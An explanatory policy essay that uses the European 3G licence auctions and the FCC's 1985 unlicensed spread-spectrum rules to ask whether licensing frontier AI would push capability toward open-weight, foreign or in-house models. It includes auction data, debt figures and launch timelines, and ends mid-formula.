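# What the 3G spectrum auctions and unlicensed Wi-Fi teach about licensing AI

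## Radio licences, unlicensed bands and AI licences

Around 2000, European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which carry data as well as voice, for more than €100 billion. The buyers went into debt and the networks opened late. Over the same years Wi-Fi, a set of standards for short-range wireless networks, spread through homes, cafés and offices in radio bands that anyone may use without a licence. On a popular reading, governments drove wireless data from 3G to Wi-Fi by selling the 3G licences and leaving the Wi-Fi bands open. Some researchers and legislators now want governments to license the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), or to charge them. If governments do so, will AI capability move to channels that they govern less, as wireless data supposedly did? Those channels would include models that anyone can download,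 foreign developers, models just small enough to escape the rule, and models that a company runs only in-house.

Economists call such a shift displacement if users, developers or spending leave a regulated channel for a less regulated one because of the regulation. That cause is hard to establish. Steve Song, who founded the wireless company Village Telco, reported in TechCentral in 2013 that Wi-Fi carried as much as 75% of smartphone data in countries like the UK. He attributed this largely to people buying Wi-Fi devices for themselves, rather than to any grand plan by mobile operators. The figure doesn't show whether cheaper licences would have changed how much data went over Wi-Fi.

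### Spectrum and interference

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that can carry a signal through the air. A transmitter sends out a wave and varies its strength, its frequency or some other feature to encode information. A receiver tunes to one frequency, filters out the others and recovers the information. Engineers count frequency in hertz, or cycles per second, so a station at 93.1 megahertz sends a wave that completes 93.1 million cycles each second. Low frequencies travel far and pass through walls well. Higher ones fade sooner but leave room for wider channels, and channel width largely settles how much data a network can carry. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the limit:

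C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most bits per second the channel can carry, B is its width in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Doubling the width at the same S/N doubles the limit, while doubling the signal power adds at most one bit per second per hertz. Mobile operators therefore compete hard for wide blocks of spectrum.

Transmitting on a frequency does not use it up, and radio waves can pass through each other unharmed. Interference occurs in the receiver, which may fail to separate the intended signal from others that arrive at the same time. For example, if two nearby FM stations both broadcast at 93.1 megahertz, listeners get neither (Fraser Institute, *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023). Better filters and denser networks let more users share the same frequencies, so the number of stations that can operate is not fixed. *The Invisible Infrastructure*,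 a policy brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), attributes the scarcity of spectrum both to these technical limits and to the legal rules that determine how many licences exist and who may transmit.

Regulators deal with interference in two main ways. One is the exclusive licence, a government grant of the right to transmit on stated frequencies in a stated area for a stated time. For mobile networks, the term is typically 15 years, according to Song. The holder can usually transmit at higher power, ask the regulator to step in if someone else interferes, and often resell the right. A company planning to build thousands of masts wants that assurance before it spends the money.

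The other way is to regulate the equipment. Anyone may transmit in an unlicensed (or licence-exempt) band, provided the device keeps within technical limits, above all on power. Weak signals fade over a short distance, so every flat in a tower block can run its own network on the same few channels. The manufacturer obtains equipment authorisation, an official approval of the type of device before sale, and the buyer then needs no permission. US rules of 1985 opened the way for Wi-Fi on these terms.

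Unlicensed radio use is still regulated. In Britain every radio user must hold a licence or fall under an exemption, and transmitting without either is a crime, according to *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom must exempt types of equipment that are unlikely to cause undue interference, but exempt users get no protection from one another, according to its *Licence-exempt radio use* (2010). In America, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General conditions of operation* (1989), an unlicensed device must cause no harmful interference and must accept any interference it receives. Its operator must switch it off if the US regulator finds that it is causing harmful interference, and never acquires a right to the frequency, however long the use has lasted.

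### Coase and the sale of licences

For most of the twentieth century, officials chose who got a radio licence. The United States began licensing radio stations in 1912, out of concern for safety at sea. From 1927 to 1981 its regulators, the Federal Radio Commission and then the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), held hearings at which rival applicants argued over who would best serve the public interest. The Supreme Court endorsed government control in 1943 on the ground that there is a natural limit to how many stations can operate without interfering with one another.

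The economist Ronald Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, thought that this argument would apply equally to land, labour and capital, which are also scarce, yet nobody concludes that a commission must hand them out. If one person could plant a field, a second build a house on the crop and a third knock the house down for a car park, there would be chaos, but the cause would be the lack of property rights in the field. Coase proposed that the government define rights to frequencies, sell them, and let the holders trade. Two neighbouring stations could then bargain over how much interference each would tolerate and at what price. Coase's aim was to get the most value out of the spectrum, which might mean accepting some interference if the services that caused it were valuable enough.

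Leo Herzel, a law student at Chicago, suggested auctioning frequencies in 1951, before Coase did. Neither proposal was well received. When Coase put the case to the FCC in 1959, the first question was "is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. New Zealand held the first such auctions in 1989, and the FCC followed in 1994. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that the FCC had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008, and describes the reform as a textbook success.

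People still disagree about whether Coase's reasoning also counts against unlicensed bands. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that it supports both licensed and unlicensed bands. That seems right, at least for home networks, since making every household buy a channel for its router would require a market that cost more to run than the channels are worth. Hazlett and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that clever devices have made property rights in spectrum obsolete.

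### Frontier AI, computation and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and analyse images, among other tasks. These abilities come from training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers feed enormous amounts of data to a neural network, a web of simple connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a finished model consists mostly of a very long list of them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can afford that, so a regulator would have few firms to watch, which is part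 of the appeal of licensing.

Much of the money goes on computation. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because computation is already tracked. Joel Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies meter and bill the use of their chips by the hour, whereas judging what a model is capable of takes expertise and leaves room for argument. A rule can then apply only above a set amount of computation, called a threshold. But training computation tracks capability less closely than it used to. The *International AI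 Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use.

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. People often call such models open source, but developers usually withhold the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. It also cannot see who uses the published weights or for what, and users can remove the safeguards with some further training and share the altered model. Open weights also let hospitals keep sensitive data on their own machines, let outside researchers examine a model directly, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt it to their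 needs.

The gap between open and closed models matters here because few users would switch to an open model that was much less capable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI and its regulation, describes the gap as closing rapidly. However, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of hardware and skill.

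### Three meanings of "licence"

The word "licence" covers three things that can exist separately: an exclusive right to a scarce resource, a permission that officials grant on safety grounds, and a charge.

At the time of the 3G awards, the European Union's *Directive 97/13/EC* (1997) normally entitled any firm that met the published conditions to a telecommunications licence, for a fee that covered only administrative costs. A government could limit the number of licences only where the efficient use of radio frequencies required it or, for a time, where telephone numbers ran short. It could add a further charge only where a resource was scarce, and had to set that charge with a view to the best use of the resource. This provision was the legal basis for the large 3G payments.

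A 3G licence was mainly an exclusive right to use spectrum, and the charge for much the same right could vary enormously. British operators had originally paid around £40,000 for their second-generation licences, which officials awarded by comparing applicants' business plans in a "beauty contest". The winners of the five 3G licences paid £22.5 billion at auction. Both figures come from Binmore and Klemperer (2002), *The Biggest Auction Ever*. The 3G licences also carried conditions, such as a duty to cover 80% of the UK population by 2007, but none was meant to protect the public from a dangerous product.

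Most proposed AI licences are safety permissions, which would require a developer to satisfy officials before training, releasing or running a covered model. There is no technical need for exclusive rights, since one company's training run does not interfere with another's. Companies do compete for chips, but they already pay for those. Christoph's proposal is an exception, in which the law alone would create scarcity. It would cap the computation available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to obtain tradable permits for it. Part of the proceeds from permit auctions would go to safety work. A developer that showed stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

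| | Exclusive right to something scarce | Permission on safety or technical grounds | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G licence | Yes, a block of frequencies | A minor part: technical and coverage conditions | Huge in some auctions, almost nothing in some beauty contests |
| Wi-Fi router | No | Yes, approval of the type of device before sale | None for the frequencies |
| Most AI licence proposals | No | Yes, the main purpose | Not the purpose |
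| Christoph's computing permits | A share of a capped total | In part, through the discount for safeguards | Yes, the price of the permits |

This comparison casts doubt on the usual pairing of 3G with licensed AI and Wi-Fi with unregulated AI. The closest radio equivalent to a safety check on a model before release is the approval of a router before sale, which is part of how Wi-Fi is regulated. Wi-Fi spread under a cheap, mandatory technical check that applied to the product and required nothing of the buyer.

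### The chain of claims

Four claims must hold for the history of radio to be a reason to expect that AI licensing will push capability elsewhere. Later sections test each in turn. If any claim fails, licensing might still have that effect, but for other reasons.

The argument starts with the claim that the licence fees slowed 3G because companies that had borrowed heavily to pay them had less to spend on masts. Binmore and Klemperer disagree. They argue that the fee was a sunk cost, money that no later decision could recover, so a firm that expected to profit from building a network should have built it whatever the licence had cost. They concede that a firm short of credit might have been unable to build, but doubt that many highly profitable investments fell through for that reason. They led the team of economists that advised the British government on its auction, and finished this draft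 of their paper in September 2001, too early to see how the network construction would turn out.

3G may have helped Wi-Fi by arriving late or by being expensive, and one could be true without the other. Binmore and Klemperer argue that licence fees paid as a past lump sum should not raise the price of calls and data, because operators charge as much as the market will bear regardless. If so, the fees could have helped Wi-Fi only by making 3G late. But Wi-Fi might have spread just as fast if 3G had been cheap and on time, since it does a different job, linking devices to a fixed line over a few metres.

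Applying the 3G case to AI assumes that rules on developers would work in the same way as the 3G fees. One difference is that a safety permission need not involve a large payment, so it need not create the debt that supposedly held up 3G. But a developer would face the testing, the waiting and the risk of refusal again with each new model. Unlike a sunk fee, these burdens can change what the developer does next. So can permits that a developer must buy for each unit of computation. Such permits resemble a royalty more than a lump sum, and Binmore and Klemperer accept that firms would pass royalties on to consumers, at least in part. AI rules could therefore displace more activity than the 3G fees did, for reasons unrelated to the radio precedent.

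Last, the channel that receives the displaced activity would have to be less safe. Wi-Fi was not less safe in any way that troubled regulators, because its power limits kept the harm that any one device could do small. Users of an open-weight model, by contrast, can remove its limits. How much worse this makes things depends on the type of harm. Tse and colleagues, writing for the policy group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, list several ways open release makes deliberate misuse easier. They leave out the danger that humans lose control of an AI system, for lack of substantial evidence that open release increases it. The other channels do not share the particular weakness of open weights. A foreign developer may answer to its own regulator, and a company that keeps a model in-house can still switch it off.

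## The European 3G auctions and what followed

In December 1998 the European Union told its member states to prepare for operators to open 3G networks by 1 January 2002. The networks would use one technical standard, UMTS, and mostly the same frequencies, so that phones would work across borders. But each government decided how many licences to issue, how to pick the winners and what to charge, as the European Commission's *The Introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001) recounts. Finland gave away four licences in March 1999 after a beauty contest, and Spain awarded four in March 2000 for modest upfront fees. Britain then held the world's first 3G auction.

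### The British auction

The Radiocommunications Agency, which managed British spectrum, offered five licences that would run until the end of 2021. Four companies, Vodafone, BT, Orange and One2One, already had mobile networks in Britain. With five licences, at least one newcomer had to win, and the agency reserved the largest, licence A, for newcomers. Nine newcomers put down the £50 million deposit, so thirteen companies took part.

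The agency used a simultaneous ascending auction, which works like the sale of a painting at Sotheby's, except that the prices of several lots rise together and none is final until bidding has stopped on all of them. No company could win more than one licence. In the first round, each bidder named a price for one licence of its choice. After that, the top bidder on each licence could not bid, while everyone else had to raise the price of some licence by at least a set percentage or leave the auction, though each company could skip three rounds. The agency revealed all the bids after every round. When only five bidders remained, each was the top bidder on a different licence and paid its last bid.

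Bidders keep moving to whichever licence looks like the best value, so competition for one licence pushes up the price of the others. *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, illustrates this with an invented example. A company first bids 70 for licence A. When a rival outbids it, the company switches to licence E, which is cheaper, and takes the lead there with 60. When it is outbid again, it returns to A and wins with a bid of 130, because nobody bids again on any of the five licences.

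Such an auction should also put the licences in the hands of the firms that value them most, and Binmore and Klemperer give a short proof. Suppose the bidding stops with firm 1 holding licence A at price a and firm 2 holding licence B at price b. Write α₁ and β₁ for what A and B are worth to firm 1, and α₂ and β₂ for what they are worth to firm 2. Firm 1 could have bid on B and chose not to, so, ignoring the small minimum raise,

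α₁ − a ≥ β₁ − b

By the same reasoning, β₂ − b ≥ α₂ − a. Add the two and the prices cancel:

α₁ + β₂ ≥ α₂ + β₁

Swapping the licences would therefore not raise their total value to the two firms. The losers dropped out because neither licence was worth its price to them. The proof assumes that firms know what a licence is worth to them, but in 2000 nobody knew this with much confidence.

Bidding opened on 6 March 2000 at little more than the combined reserve price of £500 million. In January, the government's advisers had estimated that the sale would raise between £1 billion and £3 billion. The first company dropped out in round 94, as the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, and four more followed almost at once. Several had arranged funding up to about £2 billion. The last to leave was NTL Mobile, a joint venture between a cable company and France Telecom. It had bid hard for licence A,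 and after giving that up it bid the smaller licences up to around £4 billion each.

The auction ended on 27 April, after 150 rounds, with a total of £22.48 billion. Vodafone paid £5.96 billion for licence B, the largest of the four open to incumbents. BT, One2One and Orange paid between £4.0 billion and £4.1 billion each for smaller ones. TIW, a North American company, won licence A for £4.38 billion. The Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa soon took over TIW's British venture, and in July it sold 35% of the venture to the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo and the Dutch operator KPN, at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion. So other companies shared the bidders' optimism that summer. By October 2001 both BT and Vodafone had said they overpaid.

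They had bid when telecom shares were at an all-time peak. One2One and Orange had delayed the auction until then by going to court over a rule that would have made them carry a newcomer's calls while it built its own network. The National Audit Office thinks the delay probably added billions of pounds to the proceeds. High share prices suggested that money for the networks would be easy to raise, and gave the incumbents more to lose if they failed to win a licence.

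### What each country charged

The table takes its results for the fifteen countries then in the EU from Gruber (2002), *Radio spectrum fees as sunk costs in the market for mobile telecommunications*, and its Swiss results from Klemperer (2001), *How (Not) to Run Auctions*. It differs from Gruber's table on four points. Finland made its awards in March 1999, according to the European Commission, and Ireland planned a beauty contest. Klemperer records an auction in Greece. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates the Luxembourg awards to May 2002.

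| Country | Date | Method | Fee per head (€) | Licences planned | Licences granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2000 | Auction | 634 | 5 | 5 |
| Germany | August 2000 | Auction | 615 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Italy | October 2000 | Beauty contest, then auction | 212 | 5 | 5 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | Auction | 186 | 5 | 5 |
| Austria | November 2000 | Auction | 101 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
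| Denmark | October 2001 | Auction | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| Ireland | June 2002 | Beauty contest | 92 | 4 | 3 |
| Greece | July 2001 | Auction | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | Auction | 44 | 4 | 3 |
| Portugal | December 2000 | Beauty contest | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| France | May 2001 | Beauty contest | 21 | 4 | 2, then a third in 2002 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | Auction | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Spain | March 2000 | Beauty contest | 13 | 4 | 4 |
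| Finland | March 1999 | Beauty contest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sweden | December 2000 | Beauty contest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Luxembourg | May 2002 | Beauty contest | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Klemperer gives slightly different figures of €650 for the UK, €240 for Italy and €170 for the Netherlands. Italy's total also differs between sources, at €14.6 billion in the European Commission's table and €12.2 billion in the ITU's.

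Spain's figure of €13 is low because it covers only the upfront payment. After seeing what Britain and Germany had raised, the Spanish government increased its annual charges, and in March 2001 the European Commission put the bill at €14.1 billion over twenty years. The government later adjusted the charges again. France's figure is low because the government cut the price to about a ninth of the original after only two companies applied for the four licences. It had first asked for nearly €5 billion a licence, three times what its regulator had proposed.

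### Why similar licences sold for €20 and €650 a head

A Swiss licence conferred much the same rights as a British one, and most analysts valued licences across Western Europe at roughly the same amount per inhabitant. If anything, the Swiss licences should have fetched more, because Switzerland is rich and in the middle of the continent. Klemperer, who had helped to design the British auction, attributes much of the variation in prices in 2000 to how many companies bid and how easily they could avoid competing.

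The Dutch government copied the British rules but offered five licences in a country with five incumbents. Newcomers could see that they would probably lose, and the strongest of them, including Deutsche Telekom and Hutchison, partnered with incumbents instead. Only one outsider, Versatel, bid against them. It stopped after Telfort, an incumbent, sent a letter threatening to claim damages if it kept bidding. The auction raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion. In Italy six companies competed for five licences, and one quit within two days, at a price barely above the reserve.

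Switzerland did worst. Nine companies planned to bid for its four licences, but the government let them join forces, and in the last week the field shrank to four. Each remaining bidder could then get a licence at the reserve price, which the government had set very low. Five days before the auction was due, the Swiss regulator was still predicting revenue of about €400 a head. The government postponed the auction for a month to try to change the rules, but the bidders insisted that it was legally bound by the original ones.

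Germany used a different design. Bidders competed for twelve blocks of spectrum and each winner needed two or three, so there could be four to six winners. Seven companies entered, and one left when the price per head had reached 55% of the British level. The remaining six could have ended the auction then by settling for two blocks each. But Deutsche Telekom kept pushing the price up, as if to drive out a weaker rival, and gave up at 94% of the British level with all six still in. Each won two blocks, and together they paid roughly €20 billion more than if they had stopped when the seventh company left.

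Austria copied the German design three months later, and six companies entered. A week before the auction, Telekom Austria, the largest incumbent, told the press that it would be content with two blocks of spectrum if the others behaved similarly. The reserve price per head was an eighth of what Germany had raised, and bidding ended soon after prices passed the reserve.

The order of the auctions also affected how many companies bid. Nobody knew in March 2000 which newcomers were strong, so thirteen companies entered the British auction. They learned a good deal about one another there, and no later auction attracted more than seven bidders. A company that had already won licences in neighbouring countries also had more to gain from the next licence, which gave the losers another reason to stay away.

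Meanwhile, the licences were losing value. The Dow Jones index of European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and then by almost half before the Danish one. A licence is worth the revenue a company expects minus the cost of building and running the network. Both amounts are large, so a small fall in expected revenue greatly reduces the licence's value. If a company expects revenue of 100 and costs of 80, a 10% fall in expected revenue halves the value of the licence.

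Klemperer estimates that bidders in every auction of 2000 valued the licences at more than €300 a head. If so, bad rules, rather than falling values, explain most of the shortfall in Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Italy. Klemperer had warned publicly about the Dutch design and so had a reputation at stake, but some of the evidence comes from investors. When the fifth Swiss bidder withdrew, the share price of Swisscom, one of the remaining four, jumped by the equivalent of a saving of €570 a head across the auction. The margin of error was €320 either way, so the jump is evidence of a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

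Falling licence values explain most of the low prices in 2001. Analysts then expected about €50 per person, and Belgium and Greece each raised about that from their three incumbents. Denmark, which had as many incumbents as licences, used sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret, so incumbents could not be sure a low offer would win. It raised almost double what most analysts had expected, and a newcomer displaced an incumbent.

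### Licence debt and takeover debt

Operators were borrowing to buy one another as well as licences. The debts of the major European mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled during 2000, according to the National Audit Office.

BT owed £27.9 billion by March 2001. It had spent £9.4 billion of this on licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and most of the rest on stakes in other companies. In May it announced its first annual loss, of £1 billion, after writing £3 billion off the value of a recently acquired German subsidiary. That subsidiary held BT's German licence, so the write-down reflects spending on both licences and acquisitions. That month Standard & Poor's cut BT's credit rating to A- and Moody's cut it to Baa1. Commentators estimated that the downgrades would add £30 million a year to BT's interest payments, which is small beside the debt. To cut its debt by at least £10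 billion, BT asked its shareholders for new money and began selling assets in Japan, Spain and Malaysia.

France Telecom spent over $40 billion on buying Orange from Vodafone in 2000, whereas Orange's British licence had cost about $6 billion. Vodafone, which sold Orange, bought licences in nearly all its markets and still halved its net debt, to £6.7 billion, in the year to March 2001. Deutsche Telekom spent roughly €15 billion on its British and German licences, and had also made acquisitions, including One2One in 1999. KPN got its Dutch licence cheaply, in a sale that raised under €3 billion from five winners, but its 15% stake in Hutchison's British venture exposed it to the price of a British licence.

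To reassure lenders, these companies had promised to pay more interest if their ratings fell. Euromoney's *Mind the step up* reports that Deutsche Telekom offered an extra half a percentage point if both rating agencies cut it to BBB. BT and France Telecom promised a quarter of a point for each step down by each agency, and KPN promised slightly more. A downgrade therefore raised a company's interest payments when it was already short of cash. Light Reading, a telecoms news site, reports that France Telecom's rating eventually fell to BBB-, one step above junk, and that the company turned to a €15 billion share issue. It gives KPN's rating as BBB. By 2002 BT and KPN had made progress on their debts, but France Telecom and Deutsche Telekom still worried bond investors, according to Euromoney's *Number crunchers turn positive on telecoms*.

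The rating agencies attributed the downgrades only partly to licences. Standard & Poor's also blamed takeovers, regulatory pressure and the cost of building networks. Moody's cited the move from a sheltered fixed-line business into riskier mobile services. The agencies downgraded nearly every telecom company, including some that had won no 3G licence.

The licence caused most of the financial trouble at MobilCom, a small German operator. The company took out a bridging loan of €4.7 billion to pay for it, and its total debt came close to €7 billion, according to IJGlobal, a trade publication on project finance. In 2001 it made an operating loss of €237 million.

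The European Commission's *Towards the Full Roll-Out of Third Generation Mobile Communications* (2002), its assessment for the EU's heads of government that June, put spending on 3G licences at some €110 billion. The Commission judged that the licences had certainly contributed to the sector's debts but were only one of several causes. A year earlier it had counted more than €130 billion. Adjusting that figure for the French price cut and excluding Spain's annual charges brings it down to about €110 billion.

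### Missing handsets and altered licences

Most British licence holders had said they would launch by mid-2002. When the Commission wrote its assessment that June, the only 3G services it could find in or around the EU were small trials on the Isle of Man and in Monaco. It objected to calling this a delay, because EU law had set a date for licensing but not for opening the networks. Still, the operators had missed their own dates, and they were behind Japan, where the government had charged nothing for licences. NTT DoCoMo began a trial there in May 2001 and a commercial service around Tokyo in October, but the service had only about 106,000 customers by the end of April 2002. Japanese customers took more readily to sending photographs over improved second-generation networks.

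Europe was short of 3G phones, and in March 2001 most models were still prototypes. Because 3G would at first cover only the cities, European customers would need phones that also worked on the older networks, and manufacturers were still designing and testing these dual-network phones. A year later the Commission reported dropped calls, software faults and weak batteries, and expected handsets to be on sale by the end of 2002. Gruber notes that Hutchison said its network was ready and only the handsets were missing. Operators also struggled to get permission for masts, partly because residents feared for their health, and the rules differed between local authorities.

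Some companies tried to save money by building networks together. The consultancy Analysys estimated that two operators sharing a network could cut their capital spending by up to 38% and their running costs by 14%. BT and the owner of One2One agreed to co-operate in several countries, including Britain. In March 2002 the German chancellor urged operators to do the same. Regulators were wary because companies that share masts may find it easier to stop competing. Sweden allowed sharing only outside its main cities.

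Governments also altered licences that they had already issued:

- Italy extended its licences from 15 to 20 years.
- Spain, Portugal and Belgium postponed the dates by which operators had to cover a given area or share of the population.
- France tied part of its reduced fee to the operators' future turnover.

The Commission disliked such changes in principle. It argued that companies could raise money only on terms they expected to last, and that governments should alter a licence only when circumstances had changed unpredictably. Gruber also questions whether the changes were fair, since companies that had lost or never applied might have bid on the easier terms. Finland and Sweden kept their deadlines, and operators there met them by building minimal networks for experiments.

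Two companies gave up. In August 2001 the Finnish operator Sonera handed back a licence it had won in a Norwegian beauty contest the year before, and wrote off its whole investment. It had not paid an auction price for the licence, but keeping it would have meant paying annual fees and building a network. MobilCom abandoned its German network and sold the equipment to other licence holders. It could not sell the licence, because any buyer would have taken on the duty to build a network, and the rules barred existing 3G operators from buying the spectrum.

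### The launches of 2003 and 2004

Hutchison, which had no older network in Britain or Italy, was the first to sell 3G to the public in both countries, launching in 2003 under the brand name 3. It then opened in Sweden, where its chief executive told RCR Wireless, an industry news service, that demand exceeded the supply of handsets. Vodafone waited until February 2004 and began in Britain with a laptop card that could receive up to 384 kilobits per second. It planned to offer the card in six more countries within four weeks, according to DW's *Vodafone Launches UMTS Service in Europe* (2004).

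Vodafone and T-Mobile started selling 3G phones in Germany on 4 May 2004. T-Mobile had brought its launch forward by a week to keep up with Vodafone (Phone Scoop, *European Heavyweights Launch 3G in Germany*, 2004). Spain followed later that month (RCR Wireless, *W-CDMA rollouts rev up in Europe*). The Irish date in the table below comes from a survey in Mobile Europe, a trade magazine.

| Country | Fee per head | Early commercial services |
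|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | October 2001 (NTT DoCoMo) |
| Italy | €212 | 2003 (3), May 2004 (Vodafone phones) |
| United Kingdom | €634 | 2003 (3), February 2004 (Vodafone laptop cards) |
| Ireland | €92 | May 2003 (Vodafone, a few phones for business partners) |
| Sweden | None | 2003 (3), March 2004 (TeliaSonera) |
| Germany | €615 | May 2004 (Vodafone and T-Mobile phones) |
| Portugal | €40 | May 2004 (Vodafone phones) |
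| Spain | €13 | May 2004 (Telefónica and Vodafone phones) |
| Finland | None | None by early March 2004 |

The European countries that charged nothing for 3G licences had no clear head start in launching networks. Finland had awarded its licences before anyone else. Yet when TeliaSonera launched in Sweden in March 2004, it and Hutchison were the only companies that had opened 3G networks in the Nordic countries, according to Light Reading's *Swedish carrier to activate 3G services tomorrow* (2004). The other two Swedish licence holders had not announced a launch date, and the regulator had relaxed its deadlines the year before. By the end of 2004, UMTS had more than 16 million customers on 60 networks in 25 countries, according to a paper published by 3GPP, which sets the UMTS standard.

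## How unlicensed rules made Wi-Fi possible

The rules that made Wi-Fi possible date from 1985, fifteen years before Britain sold its 3G licences. They came out of an FCC effort to find old regulations that kept new radio technology off the market, and were not written with the internet in mind.

### An unpopular proposal

In the late 1970s Michael Marcus, an electrical engineer at a Pentagon think-tank, was working on protecting military radios from jamming. One defence was spread spectrum, which sends a signal over a much wider band than the message needs. A frequency-hopping transmitter jumps between channels in an order shared with the receiver. A direct-sequence transmitter turns each bit into a rapid string of shorter pulses, and the receiver uses the same string to pick the signal out of the noise. With either method, jamming one narrow channel does little damage.

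At an Army meeting in the summer of 1979, Marcus met Stephen Lukasik, the FCC's new chief scientist, who asked which technologies regulation was holding back. Marcus named spread spectrum and two others, and soon joined the FCC. His own account, Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*, says that existing rules made civilian use doubtful and that companies were reluctant to invest in a product the FCC might refuse.

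The research organisation MITRE studied spread spectrum for the FCC in 1980, found no strong demand for it in industry, and concluded that it would cost more because it was more complex, according to the Information Economy Project's *The Genesis of Unlicensed Wireless Policy* (2008). The FCC opened an inquiry in 1981 (Docket 81-413). Hewlett-Packard supported it and most of the industry opposed it, Marcus recalls in *Commercial Spread Spectrum Background*. Users of other bands did not want newcomers near them, so in May 1984 the FCC narrowed the proposal to three bands with few radio services to oppose it. Makers of cordless phones still objected because they had asked for more channels of their own and feared that the FCC would take up spread spectrum instead.

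The commissioners adopted the rules on 9 May 1985. Within six months the FCC had moved Marcus to an ill-defined post in its enforcement arm, where he spent about seven years. He attributes the move to hostility to the decision inside and outside the agency.

### Regulating the device

The FCC's order, *Amendment of the rules to authorize spread spectrum and other wideband emissions* (1985), covered the bands 902–928, 2400–2483.5 and 5725–5850 MHz. Regulators had set these aside for industrial, scientific and medical (ISM) machines that give off radio waves as a by-product. A microwave oven, for example, leaks about a millionth of its cooking power, enough to disturb a nearby receiver on the same frequency. This interference deterred most radio services from using the bands. Jackson (2009), in *The genesis of unlicensed wireless policy*, points out that it also made the bands well suited to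 unlicensed devices. These devices would disturb hardly any other users, and the FCC could not easily give the bands to somebody else because people already had microwave ovens in their kitchens.

The new devices came under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, which had allowed low-power transmitters without a licence since 1938. The new rules let them transmit at up to one watt for almost any purpose, but required them to use spread spectrum. Jackson considers this requirement technically unnecessary, but it probably helped get the rules adopted by making them look like a high-tech measure that would cause little interference. The FCC dropped the requirement in 2002. Europe allowed only a tenth of a watt at 2.4 GHz, according to Benkler's *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* (2012), and some European governments at first restricted public hotspots.

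Part 15 devices had no protection from interference by microwave ovens, one another or licensed services. By 1995 companies were using unlicensed devices at 902–928 MHz to read utility meters and track stock. The FCC nevertheless gave licensed vehicle-tracking services another 8 MHz in the same band.

These conditions all applied to equipment, which the FCC had to authorise before sale. Carter (2009) even says in *Unlicensed to kill* that the rules deal only with the power and modulation of devices, and not with spectrum at all. So the FCC still regulated unlicensed devices, but it left their users almost entirely alone.

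The FCC already knew what it cost to license the users of cheap radios. During the craze for citizens' band (CB) radio, manufacturers put a licence application in every box. Most buyers threw it away, but enough of them posted it that printing and mailing the licences came to about half of the FCC's computer budget. Jackson, who worked there at the time, also calculates how little spectrum a small device takes up. The unit is the MHz-pop, one megahertz over an area where one person lives. Suppose that the signal from a car key reaches 30 people, is a fortieth of a megahertz wide, and lasts 0.05 seconds a day in total, out of ten busy hours (36,000 seconds). The key then occupies

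30 × 1/40 × 0.05/36,000 ≈ 0.000001 MHz-pop

At the auction prices of the time, about a dollar per MHz-pop, a car key's use of spectrum was worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. The time a driver would spend reading the first line of a licence form is worth more. The gap is smaller for a Wi-Fi router, which transmits far more than a key.

### From office networks to the iBook

The first real product under the new rules, a wireless local network, appeared in 1988. The second linked electronic musical instruments and was popular with rock musicians. By 1989, several manufacturers offered approved equipment, according to *License-Free Spread Spectrum Packet Radio* (Broscius, 1989). In 1990 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, formed the 802.11 working group to write a common standard for wireless local networks. The group took seven years to finish the first version, which carried 2 megabits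 per second.

Some early manufacturers cut corners. One sold a transmitter that hopped between frequencies with a receiver that listened to only one of them, which was cheap but threw away most of the benefit of spreading. Competitors complained, and in 1990 the FCC changed the rules. FCC (1990) announced the amendments as a way to allow more designs, but they also required direct-sequence devices to achieve a processing gain of at least 10 decibels. Processing gain measures how much the receiver improves the ratio of signal to noise by undoing the spreading. For a simple design it is roughly

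G = 10 log₁₀ (chips per bit)

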